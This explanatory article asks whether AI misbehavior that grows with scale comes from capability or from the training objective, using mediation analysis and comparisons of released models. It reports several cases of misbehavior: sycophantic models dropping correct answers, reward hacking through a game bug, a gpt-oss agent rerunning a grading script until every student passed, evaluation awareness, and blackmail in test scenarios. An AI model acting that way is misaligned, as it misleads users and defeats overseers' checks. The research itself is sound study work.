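# Is it capability or the training objective? Finding the causes of AI misbehavior that changes with scale

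## What does it mean to separate capability from the training objective?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text. Developers usually improve one by scaling it up, which means using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), training text and computation. Scores on most tests rise with scale, but some undesirable behaviors have seemed to increase too. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that Google's PaLM models repeated a user's stated opinion more often as they grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters. This is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that in simulated driving, epidemic control and other tasks, larger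 agents often earned more of a flawed reward while serving its designers' real goal less well, which is known as reward hacking. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reported 11 tasks, found through a public contest, on which language models did worse as they grew, a pattern called inverse scaling.

Greater ability may not be the cause of the bad behavior, because a larger model rarely differs from a smaller one in size alone. It often comes out later, learns from more and different text, and goes through different training afterwards. The PaLM results show how much that later training can matter. Training the 8-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, with no change in size, raised its rate of following the user's view by 26%, while growth from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised it by 19.8%.

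The remedy depends on the cause. If a model behaves a certain way because training rewards it, developers can fix the reward, but if the behavior comes from capability itself, it will increase with each stronger model.

### How developers train a language model

Training runs in stages, and each stage has its own target. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. It lowers the prediction loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then went on to Jeb Bush,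 an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages, answered in two sentences and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect example prompts with good responses, and the model learns to predict those responses token by token. SFT uses the same form of loss as pretraining and changes only the text.

Preference training works on whole responses. People, or another model, judge which of two responses to a prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these judgments and then train the language model, now called the policy, to score well on it. In the notation of Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, slightly simplified, the policy π maximizes

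E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for response *y* to prompt *x*. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, usually the model it was initialized from, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

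Many developers add a last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check replaces the judgments. The check might run unit tests on a program or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer. In both kinds of reinforcement learning, the score is a proxy for the true reward, which is the outcome the designers want. The two can differ. A reward model may give higher scores to an authoritative tone, and a check of only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess.

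*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete run of this kind. The Allen Institute for AI trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. It then trained them with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The institute published the model from every stage, so outsiders can test the same network before and after each one.

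### Scale, capability, objective and data

Scale is the size of a training run, measured in parameters, training data or computation. These measures can grow at different rates. McKenzie and colleagues call a model larger when it was trained with more computation, but they warn that this can make comparisons between model families misleading, because different families balance parameters and data differently.

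Capability is what a model can do when it tries. It must be measured separately from the misbehavior under study, because if a researcher judged a model's capability by how cleverly it cheated, "capability causes cheating" would be true by definition.

The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as prediction loss or a reward. Data means the texts, prompts, responses and preference labels used to compute it. Researchers can change either one without changing the other, as *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) shows. Blank, Ying and colleagues used DPO to train the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on pairs in which a large model had written the preferred response and a small one the rejected response. The trained model then gave up 35% of its correct answers when a user objected. When they reversed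 the labels but kept the objective, prompts and responses the same, the figure was 0.6%. The objective also mattered, since SFT on the preferred responses alone raised the rate of abandoned correct answers less than half as much as DPO did.

None of these four quantities can substitute for another, and the most common mistake is to infer capability from parameter count. The Allen Institute's OLMo 2 Instruct and its newer Olmo 3.1 Think both have 32 billion parameters, but on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, OLMo 2 Instruct scored 4.6 and Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.6. Capability is not a single quantity either, since Olmo 3.1 Think scored lower than OLMo 2 Instruct on PopQA, a test of factual recall (30.9 against 37.2).

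Work on larger sets of models supports this. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's benchmark scores, then divides that number by the model's actual parameter count. Among open base models released since 2023, the best ratio doubled about every 3.3 months. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found that the accuracy of 93 open models on obscure facts closely followed the logarithm of parameter count (R² = 0.91), and a comparison of 100 dated models showed no detectable improvement over time at a given size. Parameter count is therefore a fair guide to how much a model has memorized but a poor guide to how well it reasons, at least across models released at different times.

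### Skills that pull in opposite directions

Capability also needs to be divided into separate skills, because they affect misbehavior differently. A model may become better at doing the task honestly, at finding an exploit, or at inferring what a user wants to hear. Improvement at doing the task honestly should reduce misbehavior, since a model that can reach the goal properly has less to gain from a shortcut. The other two skills make misbehavior possible.

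*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2025) contains a clear example of skill at finding exploits. OpenAI's gpt-oss models had to grade student assessments under a fixed policy and were told that at least 85% must pass. The 20-billion-parameter model ran the grading script, got a pass rate of 71% and stopped. The 120-billion-parameter model read the script, saw that one of its inputs set the pass mark, and reran it with different pass marks until the pass rate reached 100%.

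In the Qwen3.6 family, the larger model did better. Both models were asked to choose tests for a patient with severe abdominal pain and fever, and told to keep the cost score green. The 27-billion-parameter model chose $450 of lab tests and left out the scan. The much larger Max-Preview model recognized a possible surgical emergency, ordered the scan and accepted a red score. Over 80 paired runs, the larger gpt-oss model misbehaved where the smaller one behaved well in 10 cases, and the reverse happened in 4. For Qwen3.6, the counts were 1 and 13. Li and colleagues presume that training was the same within each family, but outsiders cannot verify this for a proprietary model such as Max-Preview. The counts therefore cannot establish that size caused the difference, though both kinds of skill do appear in the transcripts.

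Inferring what a user wants to hear is a skill of its own. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 people and then had models explain political topics to them given that history. The explanations leaned further toward a participant's own views, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer those views. Wei and colleagues had suggested that this skill might explain the trend in PaLM, because a larger model may be better at spotting which answer matches the user's opinion.

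### A causal diagram

A causal diagram joins variables with arrows, each running from a cause to something it directly affects. The main path here is short:

scale → capability → behavior

The objective and the data each have an arrow to behavior as well. Each also has an arrow to capability, as the two 32-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute show. The developer's circumstances, such as the year and the budget, influence scale, objective and data together. Behavior and the design of the test both have arrows to the test score.

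Three terms describe the parts that variables play in such a diagram.

- A **confounder** is a common cause of two variables that makes their association misleading as a measure of causal effect. Fires that draw more fire engines do more damage, because a big fire brings both. A model's generation works the same way when newer models are both larger and differently trained.
- A **mediator** is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. Rain makes commuters late by slowing traffic, and the speed of traffic is the mediator. Capability is the proposed mediator between scale and misbehavior.
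- A **moderator** changes the size or direction of another variable's effect. Opening a window cools a room on a cold day and warms it on a hot one, so the outdoor temperature moderates what the window does. A flawed objective may do the same to capability.

### Four possible answers

When misbehavior appears to change with scale, the cause may be capability alone, the objective or data alone, capability but only when the objective is flawed, or how researchers measured the misbehavior. These explanations predict different results in two experiments.

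| Possible answer | The model grows, training stays fixed | Training changes, the model stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | Misbehavior follows measured capability, whatever the objective | No change, unless the new training also alters capability |
| Objective or data alone | No change | A change of about the same size in small and large models |
| Capability under a flawed objective | Misbehavior rises where the objective is flawed, and stays level or falls where it is sound | A larger change in more capable models |
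| Artifact of measurement | The score moves, but a finer measure of the same tendency does not | The score may move for unrelated reasons, such as a change in the model's confidence |

Measurement deserves attention first, because a measurement artifact can look like any of the other rows. The flip rate, for example, is the share of initially correct answers that a model changes to the wrong answer a user suggests. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rate combines how strongly the model favored its answer with how far the user's claim moved it. If a claim moves two models by 2 units of log-odds each, a model that began 1 unit in favor of its own answer will flip, and one that began 3 units in favor will not. The second looks less sycophantic even though the claim moved it just as much. *Anatomy of LLM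 Sycophancy* (2026), a study of eleven frontier models, concludes that a flip rate has no fixed meaning apart from the test settings that produced it.

Lack of knowledge can also be mistaken for misbehavior. If a test marks any departure from a reference answer as misaligned, a model that has only become less capable will look worse behaved. Scoring rules can also make a gradual improvement look like a sudden new ability. If a task has ten steps and counts only when all are right, raising accuracy per step from 80% to 95% lifts the score from 11% to 60%. Larger models may also detect more often that they are being tested and adjust their behavior, but the findings conflict. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that evaluation awareness grows steadily with size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight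 Language Models* (2026) studied 11 models and found that within two families the signal for it fell with size or showed no consistent trend.

Capability alone is hard to defend as a complete explanation, since training can change behavior in a model of fixed size. Reversing the labels in Blank and colleagues' experiment changed behavior dramatically. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured how much capability models lost in fine-tuning and how much their behavior shifted. The capability loss explained only a small part of the shifts and essentially none of the variation in sycophancy; the content of the training responses explained more. However, these models were losing capability, and gaining it may affect behavior differently.

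Anyone who blames the objective or the data for a behavior also has to say which stage of training produced it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that sycophancy, which is usually blamed on preference training, was largely in place by the end of supervised fine-tuning in three open model families.

One of Pan and colleagues' experiments illustrates the third answer, that capability does harm only under a flawed objective. In the video game Riverraid, they rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's own score as the true reward. Larger agents flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints, which earn points. The flawed reward and the true one therefore rose together, and greater capability brought no general reward hacking. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start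 of the level and collected the survival reward without playing, so whether an objective is sound depends partly on what the environment lets an agent do.

If this answer is right, there may be no way to say how much of a rise in misbehavior is due to capability and how much to the training objective. Suppose a small agent cheats in 5% of runs under either a sound or a flawed reward, while a large one cheats in 5% under the sound reward and 40% under the flawed one. Removing either the added capability or the flaw eliminates all of the extra 35 points, so it would be meaningless to attribute a fixed share of them to capability. An experiment can still measure the effect of scaling up the agent under each reward separately.

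## How does mediation analysis split the effect of scale?

Mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through a mediator and the part that doesn't. Epidemiologists and social scientists often use it, for example to study whether therapy relieves depression directly or only because patients in therapy take more antidepressants. For language models, the cause is scale, the mediator is capability, and the outcome is misbehavior. The training objective has to stay fixed while scale varies, so the result describes the effect of scale under that objective.

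### Four effects

The definitions use potential outcomes, which are the values a variable would take under a given condition, whether or not that condition occurs. Let *s* be scale, with 0 for a small model and 1 for a large one. *M*(*s*) is the capability a model would have at scale *s*, and *Y*(*s*, *m*) is how much it would misbehave at scale *s* if its capability were *m*. E[ ] is an average over many runs. In this notation, the definitions in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) amount to the following.

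| Effect | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[*Y*(1, *M*(1))] − E[*Y*(0, *M*(0))] | The change in misbehavior when a model grows and its capability grows with it |
| Controlled direct | E[*Y*(1, *m*)] − E[*Y*(0, *m*)] | The change when a model grows and every model, small or large, has the same capability *m* |
| Natural direct | E[*Y*(1, *M*(0))] − E[*Y*(0, *M*(0))] | The change when a model grows but keeps the capability it would have had if small |
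| Natural indirect | E[*Y*(0, *M*(1))] − E[*Y*(0, *M*(0))] | The change when a model stays small but gains the capability it would have had if large |

The natural and controlled direct effects can differ even for one individual. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only while on a certain drug, and the drug helps this patient only when combined with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it holds aspirin at the amount the patient would take off the drug, which is none. If a doctor instead fixes the aspirin dose above zero, the drug works, so its controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero.

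The table has no controlled indirect effect. Researchers can block the path through capability by holding capability constant, but they cannot block the direct path by holding any variable constant, so they have to use the natural definition of the indirect effect.

Robins and Greenland had already defined the natural direct effect in 1992 as the "pure direct effect", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). The quantity *Y*(1, *M*(0)) describes a large model with the capability it would have had if it were small, which no training run can produce. In *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010), Imai, Keele and Yamamoto note that some statisticians are uneasy about estimating quantities that nobody can observe, while others think these quantities are important for science and policy.

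### A worked example

Suppose a coding task contains an exploit, and the relevant capability is spotting it. A small model spots it with probability 0.2 and a large one with probability 0.8. Under a flawed reward, a model that spots the exploit misbehaves with probability 0.5 if it is small and 0.6 if it is large. A model of either size that does not spot it misbehaves with probability 0.05.

The small model then misbehaves in 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14% of runs, and the large one in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 49%, so the total effect of scale is 35 percentage points. To split this effect, we need two more rates, each combining one model's spotting ability with the other's behavior.

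| | Spots exploits as often as a small model | Spots exploits as often as a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Otherwise behaves like a small model | 14% | 41% |
| Otherwise behaves like a large model | 16% | 49% |

The natural indirect effect is 41 − 14 = 27 points, and the natural direct effect is 16 − 14 = 2 points. Their sum is 29, which is 6 points short of the total. The missing points are an interaction, which appears only when two things change at once. Large models spot the exploit more often (by 0.6) and are more likely to use it once they spot it (by 0.1), and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, or 6 points.

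Whether the interaction counts as part of the indirect effect depends on which model one starts from. Starting from the small model and adding capability raises misbehavior by 27 points, or 77% of the total. Starting from the large model and removing its extra capability lowers misbehavior from 49% to 16%, which is 33 points, or 94%. Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, here 2 − (−33) = 35. In linear models without interaction, the two calculations agree. They disagree completely in an extreme example that *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* borrows from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks the disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the protein does anything alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the drug works.

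The 2-point direct effect also depends on capability. If someone pointed out the exploit to every model, small models would misbehave in 50% of runs and large ones in 60%, a controlled direct effect of 10 points. If no model could spot the exploit, both would misbehave in 5% of runs, and the controlled direct effect would be zero. The natural direct effect is the average of these two effects, weighted by how often small models spot the exploit (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2). Making the exploit impossible to spot would eliminate the whole 35-point gap, so in that sense 100% of the gap depends on capability. The figures 77%, 94% and 100% are all correct but measure different things, so a paper that reports one of them should specify what it measures.

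Researchers usually estimate such effects with a pair of regressions. VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, gives a version that allows for the interaction. Without other covariates, it is

E[*M* | *s*] = β₀ + β₁*s*

E[*Y* | *s*, *m*] = θ₀ + θ₁*s* + θ₂*m* + θ₃*sm*

For a change from small to large, the direct effect is θ₁ + θ₃β₀ and the indirect effect is β₁(θ₂ + θ₃). These formulas count the interaction as part of the indirect effect. In the example, β₀ = 0.2, β₁ = 0.6, θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 0.45 and θ₃ = 0.1, which gives a direct effect of 2 points and an indirect effect of 33. Many studies leave out the θ₃ term. With equal numbers of small and large models, that simpler regression would give a direct effect of 5 points and an indirect effect of 30. These also add up to 35, and the output would not show that an interaction existed.

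Now suppose developers fix the reward so that every model misbehaves with probability 0.05, whether or not it spots the exploit. Large models still spot it four times as often as small ones, but the total effect of scale on misbehavior is zero, and so are the direct and indirect effects. The share of the effect due to capability is therefore undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

A partial repair is just as awkward. Suppose small models that spot the exploit ignore it and misbehave at the usual 5% rate, while large models that spot it misbehave 15% of the time. The total effect is then 8 percentage points, of which 2 are direct, none are indirect and 6 are interaction. The share due to capability is 0% if we start from the small models and 75% if we start from the large ones.

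A "share due to capability" is therefore valid only for a stated training objective. Comparing the effects of scale under the two rewards (35 points and zero) requires a factorial design, in which models of each size are trained with each reward.

### What must be true for the split to be valid?

A researcher with real models can observe the 14% and the 49%, but not the other two rates. Imai and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, those two can be calculated from ordinary data. The 41%, for example, is the average of the misbehavior rates of small models that spotted the exploit (50%) and small models that missed it (5%), weighted by how often large models spot or miss it: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 5 = 41. This works only if the small models that spotted the exploit are otherwise comparable to those that missed it.

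VanderWeele lists four conditions. After adjustment for whatever the researcher has measured, there must be:

1. no common cause of scale and misbehavior;
2. no common cause of capability and misbehavior;
3. no common cause of scale and capability;
4. no common cause of capability and misbehavior that scale itself affects.

Released models usually violate the conditions on scale (1 and 3), because newer models tend to be both larger and differently trained. An experimenter can satisfy both conditions by training several sizes with one recipe, because nothing else about the models then influences the choice of size.

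Controlling scale in this way does not ensure that condition 2 holds, because nobody assigned the models their capability. VanderWeele shows how misleading the results can be with an example from a randomized trial of therapy for depression. Patients who received the therapy had fewer symptoms after three months, but they also took more antidepressants. A standard mediation analysis suggested that antidepressants made depression worse. The trial had not randomized antidepressant use, and the patients who took antidepressants were most likely in harder circumstances to begin with, such as bereavement or trouble in a relationship.

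The problem is hard to avoid with language models. The calculation compares models of equal size and unequal capability, and such models usually differ because they were trained differently. For example, the Allen Institute's two 32-billion-parameter models have very different mathematics scores. Heavy training on code with automatic tests could make a model both better at finding exploits and more inclined to do whatever passes a test, and the skill would then seem to have caused the inclination. Training every model of a given size the same way would remove this confounding, but it would also remove most of the variation in capability that the calculation needs.

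Researchers could instead compare a single model's runs across tasks, separating those where it noticed the exploit from those where it didn't. This holds training fixed, but tasks with exploits that are easy to notice may differ in other ways, such as how hard they are to solve honestly. Randomly varying how visible the exploit is within each task would help.

### Training that depends on size

Condition 4 fails when developers choose data or post-training to suit the size of the model. Suppose a developer gives long reinforcement learning on coding tasks to 20% of its small models and 80% of its large ones, because small models succeed too rarely to learn much from it. After long training, 90% of models can spot exploits, compared with 10% of the others. Long training also teaches models to write the expected test answers straight into the program, a crude form of cheating that doesn't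 require the ability to spot exploits. Models with long training do this in 40% of runs and the others in 5%.

In this example, spotting exploits has no effect on cheating. Yet cheating rises with size from 12% to 33%, and the standard formula would attribute 11 of those 21 percentage points to the ability to spot exploits. Long training confounds the relationship between capability and misbehavior, and it is also one of the routes by which scale affects misbehavior. A researcher who ignores training length gets the false 11 points. One who compares only models with the same post-training finds no effect of scale, because scale works entirely through the choice of training. This correctly shows what size does when training stays the same, but it doesn't split the original 21-point rise into parts.

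Even complete records of the post-training would not be enough to recover the natural effects. Imai and colleagues explain that measuring this kind of confounder helps only if we make a further assumption, such as Robins's assumption that the direct effect of scale is the same at every level of capability. That assumption fails in the exploit example, where the direct effect is 10 points among models that know of the exploit and zero among those that do not.

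*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) describes two less demanding options. One is interventional effects, which replace the capability a particular model would have had at the other size with one drawn at random from models of that size. These effects can still be estimated when scale affects a confounder, if that confounder has been measured, but they generally do not add up to the total effect.

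The controlled direct effect needs only conditions 1 and 2. For exploits, researchers can estimate it by telling every model about the exploit and comparing how often small and large models use it. However, a model may take the hint as permission to use the exploit, and so behave differently from a model that found it unaided. For sycophancy, researchers can similarly equalize margin and push across models.

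That weakness reflects a more general assumption. Imai and colleagues point out that writing the outcome as *Y*(*s*, *m*) assumes that it depends on the mediator's value and not on how that value came about. A small model might reach a given capability score through longer pretraining, imitation of a larger model or reinforcement learning, and there is no reason to expect the three versions to misbehave equally. The methods also require overlap, which means that models of each size must have some chance of reaching each level of capability. If no small model trained by a given recipe can do what the large one does, the data provide no way to estimate *Y*(0, *M*(1)). Newer small models match older large ones on many tests, but using them brings back the differences in date and training.

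Even in a randomized experiment, no test on the data can show that there are no unmeasured confounders. Imai and colleagues therefore recommend sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn the result. But Schuler and colleagues cite reviews of published mediation studies, mostly in psychology and health, in which fewer than 5% of the studies included any sensitivity analysis.

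### Noisy capability scores

Benchmarks measure capability with error, and in simple linear models this error makes the indirect effect look too small. Schuler and colleagues consider a score with a reliability of 0.80, meaning that 80% of its variance reflects real differences and the rest is noise. The estimated indirect effect is then about 20% too small. The estimated total effect doesn't change, because it doesn't involve the mediator, so the estimated direct effect is too large by the same number of points. If the true split were 25 points indirect and 5 direct, the estimate would be 20 and 10. A reader might then overestimate the effect that size has on its own, because half of the estimated direct effect is measurement error.

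When the reliability is known, *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis* (2020) corrects the estimated indirect effect by dividing it by the reliability, then subtracts the result from the total effect to get the direct effect. Here the corrected indirect effect is 20 / 0.80 = 25, which leaves a direct effect of 5.

For scaling studies, though, the relevant reliability is that among models of the same size, because the regression already holds scale fixed. This can be much lower than the overall reliability. If 80% of the variance in a benchmark score comes from differences between sizes, 10% from real differences among models of the same size and 10% from noise, the overall reliability is 0.90. Among models of the same size it is only 0.50, so the estimated indirect effect is half what it should be.

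The correction also assumes that the errors are random. This assumption fails if a model raises its benchmark score by exploiting the benchmark's checker, because the misbehavior then raises the measured capability that is supposed to explain it. The correction also doesn't help when the benchmark tests the wrong skill, such as factual recall instead of the ability to find exploits.

### Mediation inside a single model

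Many of these difficulties arise because nobody can change a model's capability while holding everything else about it fixed. Researchers have more control within a single model. With activation steering, they can change an internal state without retraining by adding a chosen vector to the network's activations while it runs.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used steering to study when a model declines to answer. They asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to answer 500 factual questions, each with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They built the steering vector by averaging the model's activations on 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence, then subtracting the average for 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions.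 It abstained on 66.5% under the strongest steering toward low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest steering toward high confidence.

The researchers then divided the effect of steering between two mediators. One was a shift in confidence, which they defined as the change in the probability of the best real answer minus the change in the probability of the abstain option. The other was a change in policy, or how willing the model was to abstain at a given level of confidence. Confidence accounted for 67.1% of the total effect and policy for 26.2%.

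Steering clearly changed abstention, since the researchers set it themselves and compared the same model on the same questions. The 67% is much less certain. It is the log-odds coefficient for the path through confidence (−0.55) divided by the total (−0.82). The policy path contributed −0.22 and the remaining direct effect was −0.32, so the parts add up to a third more than the total. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear logistic model and think the relative contributions can still be interpreted. VanderWeele is more cautious and warns that the usual logistic methods are not valid for direct and indirect effects when the outcome is common, which often means above 10%. Abstention was well above that in most conditions, so the 67% doesn't show that confidence accounted for two-thirds of the 59.5-point change in abstention.

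The mediator is also a problem. The researchers steered the activations but only measured the resulting confidence, using the same probabilities that determine the answer. Gemma always gave its most probable answer, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option had the highest probability. The confidence measure therefore comes close to restating the outcome. Better evidence for the link between confidence and abstention comes from a different part of the study, in which the researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence before offering it any option to abstain. An increase of 0.1 in that confidence went with a fall of about 12 percentage points in the probability of abstaining.

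This experiment compared runs of one network, with the same parameters, data and post-training. This removes the confounders in comparisons between model sizes, but scale never varied, so even a perfect version of the experiment would not identify the effect of scale across models. The mediator was also confidence, not capability, and steering toward high confidence did not make the model more capable. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer fell from 59.2% under the strongest low-confidence steering to 53.7% under the strongest high-confidence steering.

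A path's strength may also differ between models. When Kumaran and colleagues told four models to abstain below a given level of confidence, GPT-4o gave its own confidence 1.8 times as much weight as the instructed threshold, while Gemma gave it only 0.66 times as much. The four models differ in both size and training, so the study cannot show which of these produced the difference. To learn about scale from steering, researchers would have to steer models of several sizes, all trained in the same way, to the same internal state and compare their behavior. This would estimate a controlled direct effect of scale, but not how much of the total effect passes through capability.

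## What can comparisons of released models show?

Most researchers cannot afford to train a series of large models, so they give the same tests to twenty or thirty released models and calculate how capability correlates with misbehavior. This is cheap and covers the models that people use. But the companies that built these models made many other choices that also affect behavior.

### What differs besides capability

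Developers differ in how they train models and in how much they care about safety. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led nearly all general capability benchmarks but trailed other leading models in safety. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind in capability and ranked first in safety. The companies' training methods could explain this difference, so comparing only these two models can't show that capability harms safety. Experts grading companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also found large gaps. On a four-point scale, Anthropic received 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got Fs, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The grades also cover governance and transparency, so they are only a rough guide to how much safety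 training each company does.

The post-training recipe can change a safety score directly. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest made it lie less. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a general method in which a language model judges how severe an undesirable behavior is, and the training reward falls further for more severe behavior. If a developer introduces such a penalty and increases computation in the same release, greater capability will seem to have improved honesty.

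Release date and benchmark contamination are also confounders. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that contamination occurs when training data includes the test questions, so a model can score well from memory. If the data includes the questions from both a capability test and a safety test, both scores rise, and they will correlate even if the model is neither more capable nor safer.

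### An example with two developers

Suppose two developers have each released three models.

| | Capability score | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A, small | 40 | 30% |
| Developer A, medium | 50 | 35% |
| Developer A, large | 60 | 40% |
| Developer B, small | 70 | 10% |
| Developer B, medium | 80 | 15% |
| Developer B, large | 90 | 20% |

Within each developer's models, sycophancy rises by 5 percentage points for every 10 points of capability. But in a straight line fitted to all six models, it falls by 4 percentage points for every 10 points of capability. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It occurs because developer B's models are more capable than A's and far less sycophantic than A's trend would predict. If A's trend continued to a capability of 70, sycophancy would be 45%, but B's model at that level shows 10%.

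A company choosing among the six finished models can rely on the pooled slope, since the more capable models are less sycophantic on the whole. A developer predicting what will happen when it builds a more capable model should look at the slope within developers, although that may not be the effect of capability either.

### The Safetywashing procedure

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used correlations across released models to examine safety benchmarks. They suspected that many benchmarks mostly measured general capability, which would let developers present ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

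1. They built a matrix of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, and rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They found the first principal component of this matrix, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's value on this combination was its capability score. Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56, for example, and Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored 4.85. Among 26 chat models, the component captured 70.8% of the variance in benchmark scores.
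3. They calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the capability score and each safety score, with safety scores arranged so that higher meant safer. This correlation depends only on the order of the models. It is +1 if both scores put them in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

They also correlated the safety scores with training computation, where they could estimate it. Some of the results for chat models were as follows.

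| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | +0.82 | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 | +0.83 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | +0.29 | +0.03 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behavior in text-based games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |

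A high positive correlation means the safety benchmark ranks models in nearly the same order as capability does. The correlations for ETHICS and TruthfulQA are about as high as the 0.815 correlation between the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams. A rise in a model's TruthfulQA score is therefore weak evidence that its developer did anything specific to make it truthful.

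However, a high correlation does not show that capability causes the safer behavior, because a rich developer may pay for both more computation and more safety training. A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can also still be useful for some purposes. For example, the Brier score, which measures the error in a model's stated probabilities, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy across chat models. It can still help researchers compare two ways of calibrating a single model, because the model's accuracy then stays about the same. A low correlation does not guarantee that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

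Ren and colleagues classed the sycophancy result as a low correlation because they were concerned that capability gains might be mistaken for safety gains. But −0.67 is a fairly strong association when the question is about scale, and it means that more capable chat models were more sycophantic. The correlation for base models was almost the same (−0.66). Base models have had no preference training, so such training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the base models still differed in pretraining data and release date. The results also cannot separate capability from size, because sycophancy correlated equally with capability and with computation.

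### How much do the results depend on the score and the models?

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited the validity of four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from nine developers. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The researchers scored the same labels in several ways, including specificity and balanced accuracy. Specificity is the share of harmless records that the model labels safe. Balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe.

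Across 20 models, balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlated at +0.71 with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while specificity correlated at only +0.16. So whether R-Judge seems to measure capability depends on the scoring rule, probably because recognizing danger takes knowledge, whereas a model can get perfect specificity by labeling everything safe. R-Judge's official score, F1, has the opposite weakness, since a program that labels everything unsafe gets 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers.

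The choice of models mattered just as much. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models, but 0.16 after they tested more. They also compared specificity with safety on AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks. Among seven models the correlation was −0.64, which suggested that safer models were more likely to flag harmless situations as dangerous. Among 18 models it was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven models at random from those 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation with an absolute value of at least 0.5. The correlation among all 18 is also uncertain, because leaving out one developer's models at a time gave values from −0.22 to +0.39.

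Wang and colleagues compared models' capability with their behavior in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding these acts, so more capable models tended to behave worse. Among 19 models that the researchers added later, the correlation was +0.07. With so few models, the difference could be due to chance, so it does not show that newer models follow a different pattern.

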